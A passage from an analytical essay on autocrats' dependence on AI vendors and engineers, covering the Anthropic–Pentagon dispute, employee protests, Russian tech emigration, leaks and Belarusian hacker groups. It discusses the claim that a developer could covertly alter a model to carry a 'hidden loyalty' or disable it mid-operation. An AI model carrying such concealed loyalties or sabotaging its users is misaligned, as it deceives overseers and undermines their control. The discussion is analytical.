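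The companies also answer to their home governments. Suppose a vendor earns 2 per cent of its revenue from the ruler and 60 per cent in the United States. If the US government tells it to stop serving him, it would be foolish to refuse unless he could replace the 60 per cent. A foreign battalion is unlikely to face that choice, because almost all its men's income comes from the ruler.

The UAE does gain some leverage over the companies and Washington by having the machines on its own soil, because in a dispute it could seize the building, the chips and any data stored there. War on the Rocks notes that Gulf states already leaned towards hosting government data at home, and that American rules for foreign cloud customers made local data centres more attractive. But a seized data centre would soon have trouble without its operators, and OpenAI could refuse to supply new models, so local hosting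 protects the ruler's data better than his access to the service.

Washington has good reasons not to use this power lightly. If it cut off one friendly ruler, others would turn to Chinese suppliers, as Pakistan did after Sandvine left, and American companies would lose a lot of business. But the June 2026 order suggests that these reasons may not always prevail. It affected both friendly and hostile countries, and it came from a decision about exports rather than a quarrel with a particular Gulf ruler.

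Like the vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model, a foreign supplier could also help a rival take power. A foreign government that preferred the rival could pass him information from the data centre, or make the service fail when he moved against the ruler. Its intelligence service may already know him, whereas local engineers would have to find a rival they could trust. No public evidence shows that anyone has done this with a surveillance system or a rented AI model, though it would be hard to detect.

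The UAE could reduce the risk by using Chinese as well as American systems and by keeping open-weight models ready on machines it controls. This would cost more and require local engineers who could move the work from one system to another. The UAE could also keep enough officials and police to manage for a few weeks without the models, but the ruler would then still have to worry about their wages and loyalty, which he had hoped to avoid.

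## AI companies and their staff refusing military and surveillance work

Most of the suppliers that withdrew from repressive governments did so under outside pressure, but other companies and engineers have refused work because they themselves objected to it. The best-documented refusals come from democracies, where a company can usually turn down a contract and an engineer can resign without going to prison. These cases show how much leverage technical people have under favourable conditions. Engineers will probably have less where the ruler can jail them or close a newspaper that publishes their objections.

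### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The Pentagon got it through other companies, including Palantir, whose Maven Smart System sorts and analyses intelligence. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

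In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

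Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He formally applied the label on 3 March, under two laws. The following day his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei contract language and telling him "we are very close here".

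Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked it what the measures meant for them. A vendor that refuses a government may therefore lose much more than the contract in dispute.

### What Anthropic could have switched off

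In a memo justifying the label, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports that identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael saw the executive's question alone as reason to doubt that the software would keep working.

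Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The two limits were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic could not have detected a breach. In this respect, Anthropic had less power over its client than Geedge had over the governments whose censorship systems it managed from China.

Anthropic had leverage because the Pentagon would need newer versions of Claude. The appeals court that heard the case in Washington wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Each time a client upgrades, it has to trust the developer again. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly change a future model to reflect its own moral and political judgements before handing it over, which would be a hidden loyalty. They offered no evidence that Anthropic had ever planned this, and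 they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

This concession matters for any ruler who buys AI. If the danger comes from the opacity of the technology, switching to a more compliant vendor will not remove it. Switching may even deprive the ruler of a warning, since a vendor that states its objections during contract negotiations is easier to deal with than one that agrees to everything but secretly intends to do something else.

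### Two courts, two answers

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She set aside the label under the older of the two laws, along with the ban on contractors dealing with the company. She did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and Anthropic had not claimed that the Pentagon had to.

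The second law, passed in 2018, defines a supply-chain risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review labels applied under it. In April that court declined to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were unwilling to spare one company a financial loss by managing how the military obtained AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the label.

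Those two judges formed the majority that upheld the label on 25 September. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law does not require a bad motive. The third judge, Karen Henderson, objected that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security. After Lin's decision, Thayer (2026) had defended the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential tool leaves commanders unsure whether they can rely on it.

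On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, with one label void and the other in force.

### How quickly rivals filled the gap

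OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban and said it included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Google signed a contract for classified work in April. Smaller companies also benefited. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors were suddenly calling defence start-ups.

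According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Michael told reporters on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other companies' models, and had finished moving Maven months earlier. He also said that soldiers preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but so many systems contained Claude that it stopped using it only around the start of October, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report based on the BBC's.

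Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had not affected operations. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that the replacements came from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Neither man is neutral, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells customers the ability to switch between models. Even if they exaggerate how smoothly the change went, the Pentagon replaced its main AI supplier in about seven months, during a war.

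It did so with Anthropic's cooperation. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the work elsewhere, and Claude kept running throughout. If Anthropic had been able and willing to shut Claude off on the day of the ban, analysts would have lost a tool they used daily, with no replacement ready. Michael admitted that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, and said its priority now was to have several. Any ruler who followed the case could draw the same conclusion without going through a similar dispute.

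Anthropic had more leverage with another product. In April it announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and within weeks White House officials were discussing a possible collaboration on it with Amodei. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, had reportedly begun using it. Lin's order had suspended the ban by then, so agencies could use Mythos but didn't have to. They presumably wanted it because no rival had anything as good. A government may punish a vendor over one product while seeking its cooperation on another that it can't replace. Even so, Anthropic did not get the Pentagon to accept its two limits.

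### Staff who refused

Employees have refused more often than companies have, usually with less effect. Their most famous success was in 2018 at Google, which was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven. The project then used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage, and it later led to the Maven Smart System. More than 4,000 employees, nearly 5 per cent of the workforce, declared in a signed letter that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

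The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, and Google's revenue that year was more than $130 billion, so the company could end the embarrassment at little cost, although managers had hoped the contract would lead to much larger ones. The protest didn't stop the work, which Palantir and other companies took over. Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, and its models are now among those that have replaced Claude at the Pentagon.

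A smaller refusal at Google that year depended more directly on skill. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had declined to build an "air gap", a feature that physically isolates a customer's computers from others and that Google needed to win sensitive government contracts. Managers postponed the feature. The engineers were able to delay it because the company had assigned them the work and because other engineers admired them for refusing. But other people had the same skill, and Google later built and sold such a system.

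In September 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, wrote to the prime minister and the army's commander that they would no longer take part in operations against Palestinians. They said the unit collected private information, including health and sexual orientation, about people who had nothing to do with violence, and that this information could be used to pressure those people into becoming informers. Unlike employees of a private company, the reservists risked prosecution, since reserve duty is compulsory. About 200 other members of the unit signed a letter condemning them. The army dismissed the 43 from the reserves early in 2015.

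The unit has several thousand members and takes in new conscripts every year, so it could easily do without 43 reservists. Its surveillance kept growing over the next decade. The letter gave the public some information about how the unit worked, but the reservists who signed it lost their access to the system, and with it any chance of influencing the work from inside.

More than 1,500 Microsoft employees signed a petition asking the company to end its work for the Israeli military. The campaign behind it, No Azure for Apartheid, is named after Microsoft's cloud service. Its members held a vigil, interrupted executives' speeches and occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed at least eight of them between October 2024 and August 2025. The protests had gone on for more than a year when The Guardian reported on the phone recordings that Unit 8200 kept in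 Microsoft's cloud. Only then did Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services, and Smith credited the reporting. The protests may have made the company act sooner. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

Protests at Google against Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel, achieved even less. More than 90 employees objected anonymously in an open letter in 2021. In April 2024 others occupied company offices in New York and California, and Google dismissed about 50 people. The contract continued, and its terms barred Google from withdrawing under pressure.

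### The resignations at Google DeepMind

About 200 people at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. In 2026, the Pentagon began looking for companies to replace Anthropic, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing a deal. He wrote a set of limits for government AI contracts in his own time, had experts in military and surveillance law review it, and took the matter to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and eventually to the chief executive. Turner recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google would not give in. Google signed anyway, and Turner left.

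Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, stopped work the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal in April, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. In a parting letter, she urged her colleagues to "stay human". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with other researchers who had recently quit because they feared that AI would one day turn against humanity. Liguori objected to what Google was already doing for the American and Israeli militaries.

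Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, so her departure took nobody off the Pentagon's project. In 2018 an engineer who objected to Maven could decline to work on it. It is harder to avoid only the military uses of a general-purpose model, because the same model may plan a power grid and sort intercepted messages. Anyone who improves it helps every customer, so an engineer who wants no part in military work may have to leave the company. Leaving is a bigger sacrifice than declining a project, and it has little effect on the military customer.

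An objection from Dean might have counted for more. According to Turner, he signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, as did other people at leading AI companies: 38 employees joined one in California, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in Washington. Turner asks why Dean didn't take a firm stand against Google's own contract. Google would find few people harder to replace, but an executive with that much influence also has a career, colleagues and other projects to protect, and may decide not to use that influence.

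| Refusal | Who signed | Who left or lost their posts | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200, 2014 | 43 reservists | The army dismissed all 43 | It went on |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | More than 4,000 | About a dozen resigned | Other companies took it over |
| Google, Project Nimbus, 2021–24 | More than 90, anonymously | Google dismissed about 50 | It went on |
| Microsoft, Israeli military, 2024–25 | More than 1,500 | Microsoft dismissed at least eight | It stopped in part; the unit planned to move to Amazon |
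| Google DeepMind, 2024–26 | About 200 in 2024 | Turner and Liguori resigned in 2026 | Google signed a new contract |

The table leaves out refusals that nobody reported. Some engineers quietly turn down a transfer or a job offer, and some managers never bid for a contract because they expect trouble with their staff. After Maven, executives at other companies could see the trouble a similar contract might cause. These unreported refusals may affect more projects than the public protests do, but nobody has a good way to count contracts that a company never sought.

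### How many would refuse?

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers said whether they would support or oppose colleagues' work on different military uses of AI. About 58 per cent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 20 per cent strongly opposed work on surveillance and 6 per cent work on logistics. Many opponents said they would avoid such a project themselves, but fewer said they would resign or threaten to.

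The same year, Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. About a quarter felt negative about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, more than a third felt positive, and the rest were neutral. The most common reason for reluctance was discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the work.

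Both surveys cover only people who chose to reply, and objecting in a questionnaire has no consequences. The surveys also predate ChatGPT, the war in Ukraine and the return of the big technology companies to military work, so opinion in 2026 may be quite different. The surveillance figure is more relevant to an autocrat than the weapons figure, and it is much lower. Engineers who would never build an armed robot may be willing to build a camera network that police use to decide whom to arrest.

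Even widespread opposition among engineers may not stop a project. Suppose a country has 10,000 engineers able to build an autonomous weapon, 58 per cent of them would refuse, and the project needs 300. The government can choose from the other 4,200. But if the project needs five particular engineers, and each independently has a 58 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five agree is about 1 in 77. Opinion across the profession therefore matters less to a ruler than the opinions of the few engineers who know his system.

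### What an autocrat could take away

These refusals worked mostly through publicity. Google gave up Maven because the dispute was embarrassing and might have driven away staff, and Microsoft acted on a newspaper's findings. Both companies had customers, investors or future recruits who could read about the issue and hold it against them. An autocrat who controls the press can suppress a staff letter, and a state agency has no customers to lose. Publicity abroad would still reach a foreign vendor. Campaigners used it to get Sandvine out of Belarus.

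The law helped Anthropic much more than it helped the employees. It let employees resign, but it did not stop Google or Microsoft from dismissing those who had disrupted their offices. Lin's order let contractors keep using Claude while Anthropic's case continued. Without that order, the company might have had to give up either its two limits or several billion dollars of revenue. The appeals court's ruling shows that this protection is uncertain even in a country with independent judges, and a ruler who appoints and dismisses judges can remove it altogether.

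Experienced AI engineers would still be scarce under an autocracy, since a government can't create them by decree. But these cases contain little evidence that scarcity gave much power to those who refused. Other people or companies took over nearly all the work, in a country with several of the world's best AI developers. An autocracy with one competent laboratory would find it harder to replace those who refused. However, if the UAE lost an American vendor, it could hire another, as the Pentagon did.

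A ruler also has more reason to use force when few people can do the work. As an alternative to banning Anthropic, Hegseth threatened to declare it essential and compel it to work. He didn't do so, and a court could have reviewed the decision if he had. If only five people understood an autocrat's surveillance system, he could force them to keep working, but he would then have to rely on people he had coerced.

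## Engineers in authoritarian states who leave, leak or sabotage

Few engineers in Moscow or Minsk would sign an open letter against their government's surveillance, because they could go to prison for it. Those who object are more likely to emigrate, pass files to a journalist, or quietly do their work badly. These acts are harder to count than the protests at Google and Microsoft, since the engineers usually hide them.

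### How many left Russia

Russian IT workers began leaving in large numbers after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. An industry association told parliament that 50,000 to 70,000 had gone within a month and that another 100,000 might follow in April, according to The Moscow Times' *170K Russian IT Specialists Could Emigrate by April* (2022).

The government then contradicted itself. In May the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that 80 per cent of those who left had already returned. Ten days later the prime minister put the figure at 85 per cent, and in June one of his deputies denied that there had been an exodus. CEPA, an American think tank, compared these claims with a deputy interior minister's admission that Russia was short of 170,000 IT workers.

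More people left when Vladimir Putin announced a mobilisation in September. In December Shadayev told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, were abroad but 80 per cent of them still worked for Russian companies. Interfax's *About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022* (2022) reports both figures.

In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) estimated how many software developers had left Russia, using data from GitHub rather than from officials. Programmers share code on the site and often state where they live. He took 15,543 active developers who had listed a Russian location in February 2021 and checked their profiles again in November 2022. For comparison, he did the same with 19,808 developers in ten nearby countries outside the war.

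| Profile in November 2022 | Russia | Comparison countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lists a new country | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Lists no usable location | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| No longer exists | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The share of developers who listed a new country roughly matches Shadayev's figure of one in ten. Including those who hid their location raises it to about a quarter, close to the estimate in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023) that one developer in four may have left. But some of those who hid their location probably stayed in Russia and did so because a Russian address had become awkward. People who write public code may also have more contacts abroad than programmers at a ministry, so a smaller share of government engineers could have left.

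Wachs also found that those who left had contributed more code and were better connected to other developers than those who stayed. Russia may therefore have lost more than a tenth of its skill when it lost a tenth of the workforce.

It is unclear how many have come back, because the Russian and Ukrainian governments give conflicting figures and, being at war, both have reason to mislead. In April 2024 the Russian ministry said that two thirds had returned and that the IT workforce had grown by 13 per cent in 2023 to 857,000, according to The Moscow Times' *Two-Thirds of Tech Workers Who Fled Country Have Returned* (2024). That is an increase of about 99,000, nearly as many as Shadayev had counted abroad, but the total does not distinguish new graduates from experienced engineers. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service claims in *russia’s IT Industry Loses Personnel and Control* (2025) that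 only about 300 specialists return each year.

The Moscow Times (2024) reported that most of the emigrants were working remotely for Russian companies from countries such as Armenia, Georgia and Serbia. This limits the economic damage of their leaving, but it endangers the ruler if any of them work on sensitive systems, because an engineer in Tbilisi may still be able to change the software even though the Russian police can no longer arrest him.

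### A surveillance company that lost its founders

NtechLab makes FindFace, one of the face-recognition programs behind Moscow's camera system. Its founders, Artem Kukharenko and Alexander Kabakov, began arguing that the company should stop working in Russia after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020. They wanted to move the staff abroad. Masri reports in *Founders of AI company NtechLab say they resigned over projects in Russia* that most shareholders backed the managers, who wanted to stay. One founder left the country in December 2021 and the other in March 2022.

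The company disputes part of this. It told Reuters that the board had decided unanimously to stay and that nobody, including the founders, had used a veto. The founders replied that the question never came to a vote, according to The Insider's *Founders of facial recognition software developer NtechLab resign*. If the company is right, the founders could have vetoed the decision and didn't. They also faced a shareholder with close ties to the ruler, the state defence conglomerate Rostec, which had bought part of NtechLab in 2018.

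Kukharenko had been NtechLab's head of research, so his departure is a fair test of whether such a company depends on its best-known engineer. Anti-Malware.ru (2023), citing the company's figures, reported that revenue rose by 35 per cent in 2022, the year of the exodus. Some of that growth came from foreign sales, which almost doubled. Revenue reached a record 2 billion roubles in 2025, and more than 70 Russian regions now use the company's technology, according to www1.ru's *Russian AI developer NtechLab entered foreign markets and earned billions* (2026). Rostec (2026) says that the software helped police in the Novosibirsk region catch almost 3,000 people in 2025, 60 per cent more than the year before.

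These claims come from a company and its part-owner, and sales don't measure how well the software works. NtechLab might have grown faster if its founders had stayed. But there is no sign that the police lost anything they already had when the founders left. By then the founders had turned their research into a product that other people could maintain and sell.

Some of the remaining work needs very little skill. TBIJ's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) found that people on Toloka, an online platform for small paid tasks, were helping to train face-recognition software for NtechLab and another Moscow supplier, Tevian. The platform still carried such tasks after the invasion. Workers who earn pennies per task have no leverage and may not know what the task is for.

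Other Russian projects have gone badly without any known disloyalty. The FSB, the domestic security service, hired a company in Kazan called Mikord to build an AI system, nicknamed "Spider", that would scan the news for opposition figures and predict protests. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, Mikord had won large state contracts through its ties to former senior officials, and its developers couldn't make the system work. FSB officers kept writing their daily summaries with older tools. This looks like the loyalty-competence trade-off applied to a vendor, since the state chose a company that was well connected but poor at the job. The exodus may have made good developers harder to find, but The Insider doesn't blame it for the failure.

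Russia has also automated less than its reputation suggests. In May 2026 only about 7 per cent of its 15 million cameras, or roughly a million, were connected to AI. A shortage of engineers could be one cause, along with sanctions on chips and lack of money. If so, emigration has hurt the regime mainly by slowing its work on new systems.

### Who leaked, and what changed

An engineer can harm his employer by leaking files without giving up his job, provided that nobody identifies him. Outsiders cannot be sure that the source was an employee, because a leaked file looks the same whether an employee copied it or a hacker stole it.

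In February 2024, somebody published more than 500 documents from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign governments for the Chinese police and other agencies. Two analysts quoted in KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) think an unhappy employee leaked them. The files include staff complaints about low pay and long hours. The leaker had created an email account for the leak a month earlier and released everything on the first working day after the Chinese New Year holiday.

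That evidence shows planning, but an outsider could also have planned the leak, and many companies have underpaid staff. Semafor's *Massive leak spotlights China’s use of private hackers* also mentions a rival firm as a suspect, which is plausible because i-Soon was in a legal dispute with a competitor. The source of the leak remains unknown, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*, although two employees confirmed to the Associated Press that the documents were real.

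The leak mainly helped foreign investigators. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* used it to connect the company with several hacking groups that analysts had been tracking under separate names. One of these, Poison Carp, had earlier attacked the phones of Tibetan groups. An i-Soon employee told the Associated Press that managers had begun an investigation and told staff to "continue working as normal", according to TechRadar's *Massive leak reveals extent of China’s foreign hacking activities*. The company held the highest secrecy clearance open to a firm not owned by the state, so if an employee was responsible, official vetting had failed to prevent the leak.

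The Xinjiang Police Files, published in 2022, reportedly came from an outside hacker. Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, writes that a stranger acting alone took them from police computers in two counties and gave them to him without conditions. This account depends on the hacker's word. Vice notes that the BBC, which also examined the files, reported the hacking as an anonymous source's claim. An insider might claim to be an outside hacker to mislead investigators, but nothing public suggests that this source did.

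The files cover nearly every resident of one county, about 286,000 people, and show that the authorities had interned more than 12 per cent of its adults from ethnic minorities. They include photographs of 2,884 detainees and instructions for armed guards at camps that Beijing had described as boarding schools. Zenz checked the documents against each other and against satellite images and earlier leaks. The files gave researchers and detainees' families much better evidence, but the newest were more than three years old when he published them, too late to disrupt the campaign.

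Earlier leaks from Xinjiang had already made the authorities more careful. In October 2019, months after Zenz used files he found on local officials' social networks, the regional government ordered officials to move records to secure databases or offline computers and remove evidence of who was in detention. The following month, foreign journalists published two sets of secret papers from anonymous sources inside Xinjiang. Those sources may have copied the papers before this clean-up, and they may have been clerks or officials rather than engineers. Restricting access to records gives fewer clerks the chance to leak them, but presumably leaves the ruler more dependent on the people who run the secure databases.

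A third leak certainly came from an insider. *The business of censorship* (2016), from the Committee to Protect Journalists, describes several hundred pages of internal orders from the censorship department of Weibo, a Chinese social network. A former employee had collected the orders because he thought his job was harmful and wanted people to study the orders. The committee withheld his name.

Liu Lipeng worked in the same department and has since spoken about it under his own name. He may not have been CPJ's source, since the department had about 150 people. *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (Yi-Ling Liu, 2026) describes how he joined in 2011 for 3,000 yuan a month, about what a local carpenter earned. Software marked suspicious posts, and he decided what to delete. After two high-speed trains collided that July, killing 40 people, he had to remove posts from users asking what had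 gone wrong. The work began to trouble him, and he sometimes let through posts he knew broke the rules.

In one documented case, a censor named Liu quietly failed to enforce a regime's orders, and this was almost impossible to detect. Censors handled about 3,000 posts an hour, so he would have seen 30,000 in a ten-hour shift. If he let through one in a thousand, 30 forbidden posts survived, and a supervisor would have taken them for mistakes caused by tiredness.

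Software now does much of this reading. A ruler no longer has to worry that individual censors will spare posts out of conscience, but whoever adjusts the filter can spare far more. The department processed about 3 million posts a day, so a change to the filter that let through one in a thousand would have spared about 3,000 a day.

The Weibo orders also show managers disobeying the state, or at least complying reluctantly. When journalists at the newspaper *Southern Weekly* protested against censorship in 2013, managers told staff to suppress calls for protest but also warned, "Do not overkill". They didn't want Weibo to be stricter than its competitor Tencent, because users might leave. The state had left the details of censorship to a company that needed lively conversation to make money, so some criticism survived. CPJ's publication of the orders showed how this worked but didn't loosen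 the controls, which were tightening at the time.

The 2025 Geedge leak seems to have changed little. The published findings don't show that any of the company's client governments fell or gave up censorship because of it.

### Police officers and hackers in Belarus

After Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in Belarus's August 2020 election and his police beat protesters, some officers resigned and left the country. At about the same time, anonymous IT specialists formed the Cyber Partisans to expose the security services and disrupt their work. The group had carried out at least 15 publicly known attacks by 1 October, according to DFRLab's *Lukashenka’s regime confused about Belarus Cyber Partisans’ activity* (2020), which found the government's responses defensive and contradictory.

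Aliaksandr Azarau, a police lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a polling station that August. He saw most people vote for the opposition candidate, and the head of the election commission admitted to him that officials had written down the result they were given. Azarau resigned and moved to Poland, where he came to lead ByPol, an association of former officers. In The Record's *Exiled Belarusian opposition figure on how ex-cops are helping to combat dictatorship*, he said more than 600 people were involved by 2021, including some from the presidential security service.

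In January 2021 ByPol began working with the Cyber Partisans, hackers who had obtained police archives, lists of alleged informers and recordings from a government wiretapping system. ByPol's former officers knew how the agencies behind these files worked, so they could judge which files were genuine and what they meant. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (2022) reports that ByPol also built its own face-recognition system, using 10 million passport and driving-licence photographs stolen from a state database. The exiles could then use the state's own data to identify policemen filmed beating protesters, and suspected spies among the refugees in Warsaw.

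Some help may have come from officers who were still serving. Charter 97, a Belarusian opposition website, reported the Cyber Partisans' claim that disaffected members of the security forces had helped them. In RFE/RL's *Exiled Defectors From Belarus's Law Enforcement*, the former officer Andrey Astapovich said that hundreds were sending material to his group. Nobody can check that number, and exiles have reason to exaggerate it, because a ruler who believes it will distrust his own men.

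In January 2022, as Russian troops were arriving in Belarus before the invasion of Ukraine, the Cyber Partisans disabled the state railway's computers. They offered to restore them if the troops left and Lukashenko released certain political prisoners. Neither happened, and the railway repaired some systems and replaced others. A former employee said that the attack, together with ByPol's arson on the lines, disrupted Russian military transport for a week in March, but Bloomberg Businessweek could not verify this.

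Lukashenko took the hackers seriously. The supreme court declared them terrorists in November 2021, and in March 2022 Lukashenko called cyberweapons "even more terrifying" than nuclear ones. In February 2024 a Minsk court sentenced Azarau and five other former officers in their absence to between 11 and 25 years, according to RFE/RL. The police had searched Azarau's mother's home and visited people who phoned her.

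The attacks may have harmed the regime by making it suspicious of its own people. Yuliana Shemetovets, the Cyber Partisans' spokeswoman, said in The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war* that the attacks can set off a "cleansing" as the regime searches for insiders. Such a purge might remove good technicians along with disloyal ones. It might also catch the hackers' own sources, which gives the hackers a reason to attack less often.

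None of this loosened Lukashenko's hold on power. Azarau himself says the president doesn't feel threatened. Belarus also kept its surveillance running despite losing many specialists. By November 2022, 16.8 per cent of the Belarusian developers in Wachs's data had listed a new country, a larger share than in Russia. The Insider reports that a Belarusian system of more than 13,000 cameras searches old footage of the 2020 and 2021 marches, and that people have gone to prison years after taking part.

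The defectors had the knowledge that makes the vizier dangerous in Egorov and Sonin's model, but the challenger they joined had no army. About 200,000 people subscribed to ByPol's plan for a mass uprising, which depends on favourable conditions that have not come. Shemetovets has said the hackers are keeping quiet until "a revolutionary situation" arises. Kirichenko, writing for CEPA, suggests that Prigozhin's 2023 mutiny almost created one. Meanwhile, the hackers want to stay inside government systems and collect data, so they could have more influence during a coup than they have had so far.

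### Has a maintainer ever bargained with a ruler?

These cases include emigration, leaks, quiet disobedience and attacks by exiles. In none of them did a maintainer use his control of a surveillance system to make demands of a ruler or help a rival take power. Gunitsky and Schneier give only a hypothetical example of this, although a real one would have helped their argument. The Cyber Partisans made political demands, but they attacked the railway from outside. NtechLab's founders were insiders, but they argued with shareholders rather than the Kremlin, and left when they lost.

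One explanation is that maintainers rarely have enough leverage to make a threat worthwhile. NtechLab, for example, replaced its head of research and kept growing. Engineers whose skills are in demand abroad can also leave quietly, which is much safer than threatening a ruler who can imprison them.

An engineer may not need to threaten anyone, though. Russia gave its IT workers privileges in 2022 without their having to negotiate, because the government could see them leaving. If fear of losing them produced those privileges, the privileges should shrink when engineers have fewer alternatives. There are some signs of this. CNews (2026) reports that Russian IT companies have stopped hiring and are dismissing staff, and The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026) reports that the government is discussing an end to the cheap mortgages it created to keep IT workers. War spending could explain the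 mortgage proposal just as well. Cutting benefits for engineers now is also risky, since Meduza's *Four years after Russia’s wartime exodus began, another wave may be starting* (2026) reports that Russians in general are again leaving in large numbers.

Another possibility is that maintainers bargain in secret. An engineer who won a concession by threatening to let a system fail would keep quiet, and so would a ruler who didn't want others to try it. Suppose each such case has a one in ten chance of becoming public. If there have been five cases, the chance that none is public is 59 per cent (0.9^5). If there have been thirty, it is 4 per cent. So the lack of public cases is good evidence against frequent bargaining but weak evidence against a handful of cases.

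Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of known cases in which technicians helped a rival seize power, because failed plots usually lead to trials and the winners of successful ones tell their story. Only sabotage that looked like a malfunction, such as a late alert, would be likely to go unnoticed.

The more convincing explanation for the absence of cases in which engineers helped a coup is that there have been few opportunities. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that ten autocracies have each relied heavily on AI surveillance for five years, and that each faces a 3 per cent chance of a coup attempt in any year. We would expect 1.5 attempts in all. Even if engineers helped the plotters in one attempt out of five, we would expect 0.3 cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 74 per cent. In Russia, 1 million of 15 million cameras are connected, which suggests that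 few rulers yet depend on such systems to warn them of a coup.

The newness of the systems is a weaker explanation for the lack of known bargaining, because engineers could bargain at any time, without a coup. Thousands of engineers have worked on Chinese and Russian surveillance for most of a decade, long enough for somebody to have made a threat. It seems more likely that most of them are too easy to replace, too frightened or too well paid to try. The few who are hard to replace might bargain in private, and outsiders may learn of it only if a regime falls and its archives open.

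## Experiments on whether hidden loyalties in AI models can be found

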